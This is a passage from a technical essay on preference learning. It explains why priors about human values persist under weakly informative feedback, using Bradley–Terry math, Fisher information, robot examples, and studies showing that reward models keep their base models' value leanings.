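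$$\log\frac{P(x \text{ preferred to } y)}{P(y \text{ preferred to } x)} = \eta + \beta\,\big[r(x) - r(y)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward that the person would assign after considering everything relevant. The attention $\beta \ge 0$ measures how strongly the reward difference affects the choice. The default $\eta$ covers influences unrelated to that difference, such as the order of the options or a familiar format. Both $\beta$ and $\eta$ can vary between comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which $\eta$ is always 0 and $\beta$ is always 1.

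The equation comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which processing information has a cost and people decide how much to process. Attention is one divided by that cost. Xing presents the equation as a simplified model motivated by the theory, and derives it exactly only under special conditions.

If people pick $x$ over $y$ 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1, and all of these explanations fit:

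| Reward difference | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 | 3 |

In the last row, the less popular option is the better one. Xing proves that for any number of comparisons, and for any rewards and levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. If defaults are excluded, the option that wins a majority must be the better one, but the sizes of the differences are still undetermined, and an even split provides no information.

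Raters may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that is hard to see. Suppose a medical answer contains a dangerous dosage that most raters don't notice, and they split evenly between it and a correct answer. One learner's prior favours a difference in value of 0 between the answers. Another's favours a difference of 5 and an attention of 0, meaning that raters don't notice the difference. Learners like these can merge on all future feedback, in the full sense of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, and forecast every vote identically. They can still disagree about what people value, since only the second thinks the dosage matters.

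### Right majorities, wrong ranking

Most developers don't model attention. They fit the Bradley–Terry model and use the scores it produces. Xing gives an example in which most people choose correctly in every comparison, but the fitted scores still rank the options wrongly.

Take three answers X, Y and Z, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Perhaps Y and Z are nearly identical except for an obvious mistake in Z, so that people easily see which is better. X takes a different approach, so comparing it with either of the others takes effort. There are no defaults, and people see each pair equally often. These numbers are one instance of the example:

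| Comparison | Reward difference | Attention | Share who pick the better answer | Share that the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| X and Z | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| Y and Z | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are about 0.98 for X, 1.11 for Y and 0 for Z, so Y ranks first. Y looks far better than Z because that comparison is easy. The model assumes that X's lead over Z equals X's lead over Y plus Y's lead over Z. In observed log-odds, those two leads are 0.4 and 2, which add up to 2.4, but X's lead over Z is only 0.4. No scores can match all three comparisons, and the best fit puts X below Y. More votes would only increase the model's confidence in this ranking, because these are already the scores it would reach with unlimited data.

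The general condition is that the log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Equal attention across all comparisons satisfies this condition because it only rescales the rewards. Uneven attention usually violates it, so developers can look for cycles where the sum isn't zero.

Defaults can be harder to detect. Suppose every long answer gets a bonus of 2 in people's choices, whatever its quality. The log-odds still sum to zero around every cycle, so the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and the bonus becomes part of the fitted reward. With an attention of 1, people would choose a long answer 73% of the time over a short one that was one unit better, and no test of fit would reveal the bias.

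### The price of inattention

Low attention also makes feedback less informative when the learner knows the attention level and there are no defaults. If one option is better by $\delta$ and the learner only wants to know which, then keeping the chance of error to at most $\alpha$ requires at least

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{4\,(1 - 2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\,\delta^2}$$

labels, where a label is one person's choice in one comparison. The required number grows as 1/(attention² × gap²), so halving attention quadruples it. For a reward difference of 1 and a 5% chance of error, the bound is about 4 labels at an attention of 1, 324 at 0.1 and 32,400 at 0.01. At zero attention no number is enough.

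This bound assumes the learner knows $\beta$. If the learner doesn't, more labels of the same comparison only improve its estimate of the product of attention and reward difference, as with the unknown reliability discussed earlier. Learners that choose their questions adaptively face a similar limit, which depends on the total attention behind the labels.

### Votes and gaze

Xing looked for uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The dataset contains 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing dropped ties and kept only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

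Even the best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Chance alone would produce some misfit, so Xing simulated votes from the best Bradley–Terry fit 2,000 times. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in one of every twenty. The probability of getting a share of at least 4.2% by chance was about 0.008. The result was similar with other minimum numbers of votes, but weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (a probability of 0.06).

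The votes are therefore good evidence against any single scale of quality, but only modest evidence about attention. They come from many people with different requests, and pooling people who want different things can also produce inconsistent cycles. The misfit is also small, 0.0034 bits per comparison and perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for noise. A misfit this small should matter little for predicting votes, but it is less reassuring about values, because a default like the length bonus causes no misfit.

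The other dataset comes from a perception experiment. Gabriela Tavares and colleagues recorded response times and eye movements while 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The true difference between the options is known because the experimenters set it, on a scale from −3 to 3.

In Xing's analysis, participants' sensitivity to the same difference ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. By the rule for small differences, the least sensitive person would have to provide about 36 times as many labels as the most sensitive to give the same information. When participants looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, their log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, nearly as large an increase as for one step on the scale of true differences. This resembles a default, although people may also look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to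 choose it.

A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But judging angles is much simpler than judging a medical answer, and a rater who never notices the dangerous dosage may answer quickly.

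## Weakly informative feedback and how long a prior lasts

A parameter is weakly identified if it is identified in principle but each observation carries very little information about it. If the robot's comparisons differ only slightly in noise, how long its prior about the neighbours lasts depends on how fast the information adds up.

### Adding up the information

Suppose the robot already knows $w_1$, and its prior for $w_2$ is a bell curve with variance $\tau^2$. The precision of a belief is one divided by its variance. Precision is convenient here because independent observations simply add to it:

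$$\text{posterior precision} \approx \text{prior precision} + n \times \text{information per observation}$$

This follows from the logarithm of Bayes' rule, which makes the log posterior, up to a constant, the sum of the log prior and one log-likelihood for each comparison. The negative second derivative of that sum at its peak is the precision of the bell curve that best approximates the posterior there. The log prior contributes $1/\tau^2$ to this precision. A Bradley–Terry comparison between runs that differ by $\Delta$ in $w_2$'s feature contributes $\Delta^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the owner picks the first run. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the matrix version of this quantity, the Fisher information, to choose which comparisons to pay people to make.

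The posterior mean is then roughly a weighted average of the prior mean and the value that fits the data best. The prior's weight in that average is its share of the total precision:

$$\text{prior's weight} \approx \frac{1}{1 + n\,\tau^2 \Delta^2\, p(1-p)}$$

When choices are close to even, $p(1-p)$ is about 1/4. With a prior variance of 1, cutting the prior's weight to 1% then requires $n\Delta^2/4 = 99$, so $n = 396/\Delta^2$.

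| Difference in $w_2$'s feature | Comparisons until the prior's weight is 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 36 | 396 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 3,600 | 39,600 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 360,000 | 3,960,000 |

The bell-curve approximation is crude for the smallest numbers. The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so making the difference a hundred times smaller raises the number from about 400 to about 4 million. A more confident prior also lasts longer. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the robot would need 39,600 comparisons even at a difference of 1.

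Two robots have priors for $w_2$ centred on 0 and on 3, and both receive 10,000 comparisons with a difference of 0.01. The prior still has 80% of the weight, so their estimates differ by 2.4. Their predictions for the next such comparison differ by only about 0.6 percentage points, which a developer checking predictive accuracy would hardly notice. But for a pair that differs by one unit of noise, their log-odds differ by 2.4.

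### Close calls and foregone conclusions

For a given difference $\Delta$, the factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when both options are equally likely to be chosen. The sampling method in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* uses a similar weight for comparisons. It is 1/4 when the options are equally good and falls towards zero as the gap in reward grows. Shen, Sun and Ton compare a pair of very unequal options to a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer, which reveals little about either player's strength.

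If two runs differ only by one unit of noise, an owner with $w_2 = 3$ picks the quieter one 95% of the time. Cutting the prior's weight to 1% then takes about 2,200 comparisons instead of 400. If the difference is three units, the owner almost never picks the noisier run, and the number rises to about 89,000. When runs differ only in noise, a difference of about 0.8 units requires the fewest comparisons, but still about 2,000.

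The robot does much better by offering a choice that trades noise against speed. If the noisier run is also 1.36 units faster, the owner, whose weight on speed is 2.2, is indifferent between the two runs, and 400 comparisons are enough. Doubling the difference in both features reduces that number to 100.

The same holds for decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers someone who acts whenever the probability of some condition is at least $c$, where $c$ reflects how bad they think each kind of mistake is. A doctor who treats patients at a 30% probability of disease but not at 20% has a $c$ between those numbers. But if every test were conclusive, the doctor would treat only the sick patients whatever $c$ was, so no number of such decisions would reveal how the doctor weighs overtreatment against a missed case.

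An even split in the owner's choices doesn't by itself make a comparison informative, because two nearly identical runs also produce an even split. Shen, Sun and Ton tested eight ways of selecting comparisons on two datasets and three language models. One common method picks the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict and ignores how much the options differ. Two methods based on classical experimental design gave the best and most stable results.

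When the robot has to learn several weights at once, it can learn some combinations of them faster than others. Suppose it is also unsure about $w_1$, and the differences in speed and noise have a correlation of 0.99 across the pairs. The owner's choices then mostly give information about one combination of the two weights. Only about 2% of the information about $w_2$ remains after allowing for $w_1$ ($1 - 0.99^2$), so reducing the variance of $w_2$ to 1% of its original value takes about 20,000 comparisons instead of 400.

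### Rare and faint differences in real data

So far, every comparison has varied the feature. If only a share $s$ of comparisons do, the average information per comparison is multiplied by $s$, and the number required becomes $396/(s\Delta^2)$. If one comparison in a thousand varies the feature, the robot needs about 400,000 comparisons at a difference of 1 and about 4 billion at a difference of 0.01. Inattentive raters increase the number further, in inverse proportion to the square of their attention.

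Particular values can be rare in the data that developers use. For *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, with the value each mainly expressed. Information seeking accounted for 36.96% of the examples, well-being and peace for 5.94%, and justice and human or animal rights for 3.12%. If the two responses differed in how much they respected rights in only 3.12% of comparisons, and by one unit each time, a learner would need about 12,700 comparisons to cut its prior's weight to 1%.

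That is probably too optimistic, because a conversation can be about rights without the two answers differing in how they treat rights. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify whether answers on topics such as immigration and abortion supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the issue. In most pairs from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the dataset of general requests mentioned earlier, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone and style.

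Training language models on these datasets changed their stances little in most cases, but on climate change one training method raised the average probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 and another by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues then generated pairs of opposed answers to 9,453 prompts and marked the same side as preferred throughout. When the supportive answers were preferred, direct preference optimisation raised a small Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53, whereas training with UltraFeedback had raised it by only 0.02. This suggests that the stances had survived ordinary preference training largely because the data rarely favoured one stance over its opposite.

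### When the total stays finite

A weakly identified parameter can still become known if the information keeps adding up. But the information per observation may shrink over time. For example, if the manufacturer releases a quieter machine every year, the runs that the owner compares differ less and less in noise.

Suppose the difference in the $k$th comparison is $1/k$. With near-even choices, the total information from an endless series is

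$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{4k^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{24} \approx 0.41$$

If the prior precision is 1, the posterior precision never exceeds about 1.41, and the prior keeps about 71% of the weight however many comparisons the owner makes. The estimates of the two robots with priors centred on 0 and 3 would still differ by about 2.1 after unlimited data.

If the difference shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$ instead, the total grows without bound, like the logarithm of $n$, so the prior does wash out. But bringing the prior's weight down to 1% would take about $10^{172}$ comparisons, so the guarantee has no practical value.

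These two cases match the last two rows of the earlier table on Kakutani's theorem, and for the same reason. When the squared differences have a finite sum, the feedback distributions for $w_2 = 0$ and $w_2 = 3$ are different, so $w_2$ counts as identified. But each distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, so even the complete infinite sequence wouldn't reveal which value is right. The robots' forecasts of the feedback merge, but their beliefs about $w_2$ still differ.

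Identification is enough for learning when all the comparisons are of the same kind, because each adds the same amount of information and the total grows without limit. When the comparisons differ, the total information must also meet a condition. *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* (2024) extends the usual conditions to comparisons in which people also state the size of the difference. The total information must grow without limit for estimates to converge to the truth, and in proportion to the number of comparisons for the standard normal approximations to hold. The method in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* meets the stronger requirement by assuming that every pair of options makes up at least some fixed share of the comparisons.

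A stable estimate doesn't show that the total is infinite. According to *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008), a Bayesian learner's posterior mean and variance both converge with probability one under its own prior, even if it learns very little. The mean converges to the truth only if the variance goes to zero. A robot that tracks its variance can notice the problem because the variance would level off at 0.71. A system that reports only a best guess would look as if it had finished learning.

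### Learners that cut off their own feedback

The learner's own choices can also cut off the relevant feedback. Suppose the robot chooses each day between a daytime run and a late-evening run that is one unit faster and three units worse for the neighbours. Suppose also that the owner comments only on the chosen run, and that the reaction to a single evening run would reveal whether $w_2$ is 0 or 3. With $w_1 = 2.2$, the evening run is worth 2.2 more than the daytime run to an owner who doesn't care about the neighbours ($w_2 = 0$), and 6.8 less to an owner who does ($w_2 = 3$).

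Let $q$ be the robot's probability that the owner cares, and let its discount rate be 0.9. If it tries one evening run and finds that the owner doesn't care, it can do evening runs from then on, which are worth $2.2 \times 9 = 19.8$ in total. Trying once is worthwhile if

$$2.2\,(1-q) - 6.8\,q + 19.8\,(1-q) > 0$$

which holds if $q$ is below about 76%. Robot A, which starts at 10%, tries an evening run and learns the truth on the first day. Robot B, which starts at 90%, never tries one, and its 90% never changes. Robot B isn't being careless. It has counted the value of what it might learn, and by its own prior the experiment isn't worth the expected annoyance.

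*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) proves the general version for a decision-maker who follows the best possible strategy. Once the decision-maker avoids the uncertain option, it sees no more of that option's outcomes, so it stops updating and keeps avoiding the option. The opposite error tends to correct itself. A robot that wrongly thinks its owner doesn't care about noise will do noisy runs and hear complaints, while one that wrongly thinks its owner cares can stay wrong indefinitely.

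When feedback is noisy, a learner with a reasonable prior can also get stuck through bad luck, for instance if early complaints about something else push robot A above its threshold. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that optimal learning can be incomplete with positive probability, and later authors extended the result. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that this result depends on discounting, since F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that learning is complete without discounting. The threshold in the example also depends on discounting. With a discount rate of 0.99, it rises from 76% to 97%, and robot B tries the evening run too.

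Learning depends on how much time the learner spends on the uncertain option. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) gives conditions under which learning is complete in the long run if and only if that time is unlimited.

A learner can also keep experimenting and still learn nothing if it settles on a query for which all its hypotheses make the same prediction. *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets* (2018) studies a company that chooses what price to bid for a haulage job without knowing which of two models describes how customers respond. The two models may predict the same acceptance rate at some price. The paper's bidding policy takes into account what the next response would reveal, but for some beliefs it still chooses that price, and its belief then stays strictly between zero and one forever. The robot would have the same problem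 if it were choosing between weights of (2.2, 3) and (0, 0.8) and kept asking about the fast, noisy run, since both pairs give that run the same 31% chance.

Engineers who design self-adjusting controllers have known about this conflict for decades. A controller that holds its settings at the apparent optimum makes the same kind of observation every time, so it can't estimate the parameters that determine where the optimum is. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* describes a remedy by Karl Åström and Björn Wittenmark, which adds a bonus for settings whose outcome is uncertain. If the bonus shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the truth and the average performance still approaches the best possible. Experiments can become increasingly rare, as long as the total information they provide grows without limit.

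Developers who collect comparisons of a language model's own answers could have a similar problem. Once training has made a kind of answer very unlikely, raters rarely see it, so they have little chance to correct the judgment that made it unlikely.

### Ten reward models from two families

To make a reward model, developers take a base language model, pretrained on a large amount of text, and train it further on human preferences until it outputs scores. If those preferences carry little information about some value, we might expect the scores to keep a trace of the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in ten leading public reward models. Six were built on versions of Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma 2.

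Each reward model scored one-word answers to 54 variations on a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and the answers were then ranked by score. Half of the questions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The answers came from dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One dictionary covers agency (achieving individual goals, with words like "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships with others, with words like "love" and "family").

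For the question about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the question about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect what the models favour. The effects were medium-sized, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations.

The difference between the Gemma and Llama reward models is relative, since both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. On average, a Gemma model's top ten included 5 communion words and no agency words, while a Llama model's included 3.67 and 2.33.

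A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the prompt was about the best thing, Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma reward models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompt was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect a general tendency to rank certain words highly whatever the prompt.

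Comparing public reward models can't isolate the effect of the base model, because the models also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma reward models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the base models themselves. They ranked 82 nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each as an answer, and found the same split between agency and communion in both the original pretrained versions and those trained to follow instructions.

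They also compared the two models' probabilities for every word or word fragment in their shared vocabulary of 85,517, using a measure that gives more weight to answers that at least one of the models is likely to produce. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored furthest towards Llama, and "Love" scored second furthest towards Gemma, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored closer to the Llama end than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models. Differences in size therefore don't seem to explain the split.

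### Training on the same preferences

The more direct test of whether priors wash out is to train reward models from different base models on identical data. Christian and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood and the same settings for both. They trained on either about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset or 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback collection.

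In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma reward model raised its scores for agency words like "choice" and the Llama one raised its scores for communion words like "families". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, before it had closed.

That plateau is weaker evidence of permanence than it looks. Training made two passes through the data. A third of the way through training, each reward model had trained on about 51,000 comparisons, and only about 26,000 new ones remained before the second pass began repeating the data. Most of the plateau therefore occurred while the models were training on repeated comparisons, so it provides little evidence about how new ones would affect them.

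Runs with more data ended with a smaller gap, while the source of the data made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that overcoming the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

The precision formula predicts roughly this for weak feedback. If the prior had a weight of 50% after 13,000 comparisons, it would have a weight of 11% after 106,000. A prior with a variance of 1 would fall to a weight of 10% after 100,000 near-even comparisons if the two items differed by about 0.02 in every pair, or by a full unit in one pair out of 2,800. These are only illustrations, since nobody has measured either quantity for agency and communion.

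A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, doesn't fit this pattern. Reward models trained from it favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's. In the Skywork run, the gap between Qwen and the others was still open after 106,000 comparisons and, if anything, had widened. Christian and colleagues call this part of the work exploratory and allow that more data might close the gap.

They also plotted two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, each trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The gap between them was still striking. But their training objective included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this could have preserved its leanings too. The result therefore can't show how long a base model's influence lasts under ordinary training.

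All the controlled runs used small models, and the tests used one-word answers, though Christian and colleagues note that earlier work found similar patterns with longer answers. Few preference datasets ask people questions like whether love is greater than freedom, so the test questions may be very different from the training data. That makes them a poor guide to how the reward models score ordinary answers, but a reasonable way to see what remains of the prior where feedback is thin.

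### The same pattern in politeness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found something similar in language models themselves. They used a psychological model of polite speech, in which a speaker who has tasted a friend's bad cake weighs three aims: giving accurate information, making the friend feel good, and appearing to have a good balance of honesty and kindness. From a language model's choice of words in such situations, Bayesian inference recovers weights on the three aims. (This is value inference with a language model in the place of the person.)

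They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in all eight combinations of model, dataset (UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF) and two training methods. UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness, led to more weight on information, and HH-RLHF led to more weight on the listener's feelings. But with every dataset and method, Qwen still put more weight on information and less on appearances than Llama. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the profiles of the two base models didn't converge.

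One quantity, the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, did end near the same value, about 0.7, for both base models and both datasets under proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Under direct preference optimisation, it still differed between the base models. The study made only one pass through the data, so, like the reward model experiments, it can show that the base model's influence outlasts ordinary training, but not that it would last however long training continued.

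### Is a starting point a prior?

If we treat the base model as the prior and the preferences as the data, the analogy is exact in one respect. Suppose an engineer fits the robot's weights by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that makes the observed choices more probable. If the options in each comparison don't differ in noise, the gradient has no component along $w_2$, so $w_2$ stays where the engineer started it, just as a Bayesian keeps the prior mean of an unidentified weight.

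In weakly identified directions, a prior's influence falls as the number of comparisons grows, while a starting point's influence falls with the number and size of the training steps, even if the data stay the same. For near-even choices between options that differ by 1 on a feature, each step of size one on the average log-likelihood removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to the best-fitting weight, so only 1% is left after 16 steps. If the options differ by 0.01, this takes about 184,000 steps. These figures are the same for a thousand comparisons as for a million. So when a reward model stays close to its base model, the cause could be too little evidence or too little training, and collecting more comparisons would not fix a lack of training.

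A neural network also has no separate weight for each value. Changing its parameters to fit comparisons about tone may shift its scores for "freedom", even if none of the comparisons involved freedom. The nearest Bayesian equivalent is a prior that links the weights, as with the robot that changed its beliefs about the neighbours when it learned about speed. In a network, the base model's internal representations determine those links, so two reward models trained on the same preferences could generalise differently. This might be why Qwen's gap widened, though the experiments don't test that explanation.

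A Bayesian prior also comes with a measure of uncertainty, whereas a reward model typically outputs one score. Its score for "love" does not indicate whether it reflects a hundred thousand human judgments or the text the base model learned from.

On the other hand, the base model's leanings are less arbitrary than an engineer's convenient guess, because they come from a huge amount of human writing, which is some evidence of what people value. But Llama's and Gemma's leanings conflict, so at least one set must be wrong about whatever the preferences are supposed to represent.

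Not every persistent bias comes from the base model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that five strong reward models still had biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier attempts to remove them. Some of these may come from the raters, like the length bonus described earlier, and would then appear with any base model. The controlled comparisons between base models avoid this ambiguity, because both reward models learned from the same raters.

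The evidence supports a fairly modest version of the analogy. Reward models trained from different base models still differ after tens of thousands of comparisons, and for Llama and Gemma the differences shrink with more data, as a prior's influence would under weakly informative feedback. Every experiment used a finite amount of data, so none can show that a difference is permanent. Showing that would require an argument about what the feedback can't reveal.

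### A prior with a fixed weight

After training a reward model $r$, developers commonly use it to fine-tune a language model. At this stage the base model can have an influence that more feedback doesn't reduce at all. If $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage and $\pi$ is the model being trained, a standard objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

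The second term penalizes moving away from $\pi_0$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between the probabilities that $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ give to the outputs of $\pi$. The developer sets the size of the penalty with the coefficient $\beta$.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best solution has the form of Bayes' rule:

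$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ acts as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the likelihood, while $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof, which uses $\pi^*$ to rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

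This formula doesn't include the number of human comparisons. More comparisons make $r$ a better estimate of what raters prefer, but they don't change $\beta$. In ordinary Bayesian updating, doubling the evidence doubles the log-likelihood on average, so the prior's relative influence keeps falling. To get the same effect here, a developer would have to halve $\beta$ whenever the amount of feedback doubled.

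Suppose one base model considers "love" six times as probable as "freedom", another considers it one sixth as probable, and the reward model (perfectly accurate, thanks to unlimited feedback) scores "freedom" one unit higher. Considering only these two answers, the best fine-tuned models give the following probabilities:

| $\beta$ | "Love", from the first base model | "Love", from the second base model |
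|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.001% |

The odds from the two base models differ by a factor of 36 in every row, as they did at the start. Whether that matters in practice depends on $\beta$, which the feedback does not help determine.

Developers have good reasons for the penalty. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the best solution is to produce only the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward model is perfect. Reward models are also imperfect, and staying near $\pi_0$ limits how far the language model can exploit their mistakes. "Prior" has a slightly different meaning here, because $\pi_0$ is a distribution over texts, not over hypotheses about what people value.

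Real training only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from where it began. In that case the stopping point, which the developer also chooses, limits how far the model moves, much as $\beta$ does in the formula.

When Bhatia and colleagues trained the small Llama model on their strongly opposed answers about immigration, using PPO with the penalty, its support for immigration barely changed. It moved by 0.00 when the preferred answers supported immigration and by −0.02 when they opposed it. Weakening the penalty with a smaller $\beta$ allowed larger changes in further runs. But direct preference optimisation also anchors the model to $\pi_0$, and it produced the rise of 0.53, so an anchor alone doesn't determine how far a model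 will move.

Developers usually train a pretrained model on example answers before they use preferences, and in these experiments $\pi_0$ was the model produced by that stage. Bhatia and colleagues found that the stage could change stances quickly. Training on one set of real conversations raised the small Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 0.38, and most of that change came in the first tenth of the stage. The prior that the penalty preserves can therefore come from example answers chosen mainly to teach the model to follow instructions.

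A base model's leanings can reach the final system by two routes, and removing the penalty would remove only one. The other is the reward model, which, as Christian and colleagues point out, also starts from a base model. A developer who set $\beta$ to zero would still be training towards scores that partly reflect whether the reward model began as Llama or Gemma.

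## How an untested prior steers decisions

The tidying robot eventually has to choose how to tidy, and some of its options trade speed against noise. Suppose it picks the option with the highest expected reward. The reward is linear in the weights, so the expected reward of a run $x$ after feedback $D$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x) \mid D] = \mathbb{E}[w_1 \mid D]\,s(x) + \mathbb{E}[w_2 \mid D]\,q(x)$$

Only the posterior means of the weights appear here, so the robot chooses as if it were certain that the weights equalled those means. If it has seen only speed comparisons and its prior treats the weights as independent, it uses the prior mean for the noise weight. The width of the prior makes no difference, so a prior with mean 0.2 leads to the same choice whether its standard deviation is 0.1 or 10.

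The same holds when actions have consequences over time. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts a 2007 result of Ramachandran and Amir to show that the best policy for the mean reward also has the highest expected return when the reward is uncertain. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that this policy also minimises expected regret, the average shortfall from the best return achievable under each possible reward.

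Choi and Kim objected in 2011 to using the posterior mean as an estimate of a person's reward. As the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, the mean averages over many rewards that conflict with the person's behaviour, so its own best policy may conflict with that behaviour too. This is a good reason not to read the mean as a description of the person, but a weaker reason not to act on it. Suppose $w_1 = 1$ and the robot thinks that $w_2$ is equally likely to be 0 or 3:

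| Run | Speed | Disturbance spared | Reward if $w_2 = 0$ | Reward if $w_2 = 3$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Quiet | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The medium run is a sensible hedge, though it isn't the best choice for either kind of owner. But the hedge depends on the even odds, which the manufacturer supplied.

The robot's objective therefore combines a weight on speed learned from the owner's answers with a weight on noise set by the manufacturer's prior, and both enter the score in the same way. A robot that had learned $w_2 = 0.2$ from a million comparisons of noise would do the same runs as one that started with a prior mean of 0.2 and never saw such a comparison, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them tidy.

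### The cost of a wrong prior mean

Suppose the robot can put extra effort into working fast. Each unit of effort gains 1 in speed and costs 1 in disturbance spared, and the comparisons have established that $w_1 = 1$. The robot expects to gain $1 - \mathbb{E}[w_2]$ per unit, while the owner really gains $1 - w_2$. With a prior mean of 0.2 and a true weight of 3, the results are:

| Units of effort | Gain the robot expects | Real result for the owner |
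|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −2 |
| 10 | 8 | −20 |
| 100 | 80 | −200 |

Every unit of effort looks worthwhile to the robot, so it uses all it has. A more capable robot with the same beliefs therefore does more damage.

Given the same feedback, a robot with a prior mean of 3 would expect to lose 2 per unit and would make no extra effort. The choice changes at a prior mean of 1. If the owner doesn't care about the neighbours, the robot with a prior mean of 3 gives up a gain of 1 per unit by being cautious.

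A robot can make this mistake without being overconfident. It might assign a probability of 1/15 to $w_2 = 3$ and 14/15 to $w_2 = 0$, which also gives a mean of 0.2. That robot accounts for the possibility that its owner minds if it annoys the neighbours, but it takes the risk.

### When another question is worth nothing

An uncertain robot could ask before acting. The value of a question with possible answers $y$ is the expected reward of choosing after the answer, minus the expected reward of choosing now:

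$$V = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_x\, \mathbb{E}[r(x) \mid D, y]\Big] - \max_x\, \mathbb{E}[r(x) \mid D]$$

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the expected value of free information is never negative, essentially because a decision-maker can always ignore the information. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the theorem assumes the information is free, and that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain that they will update by Bayes' rule.

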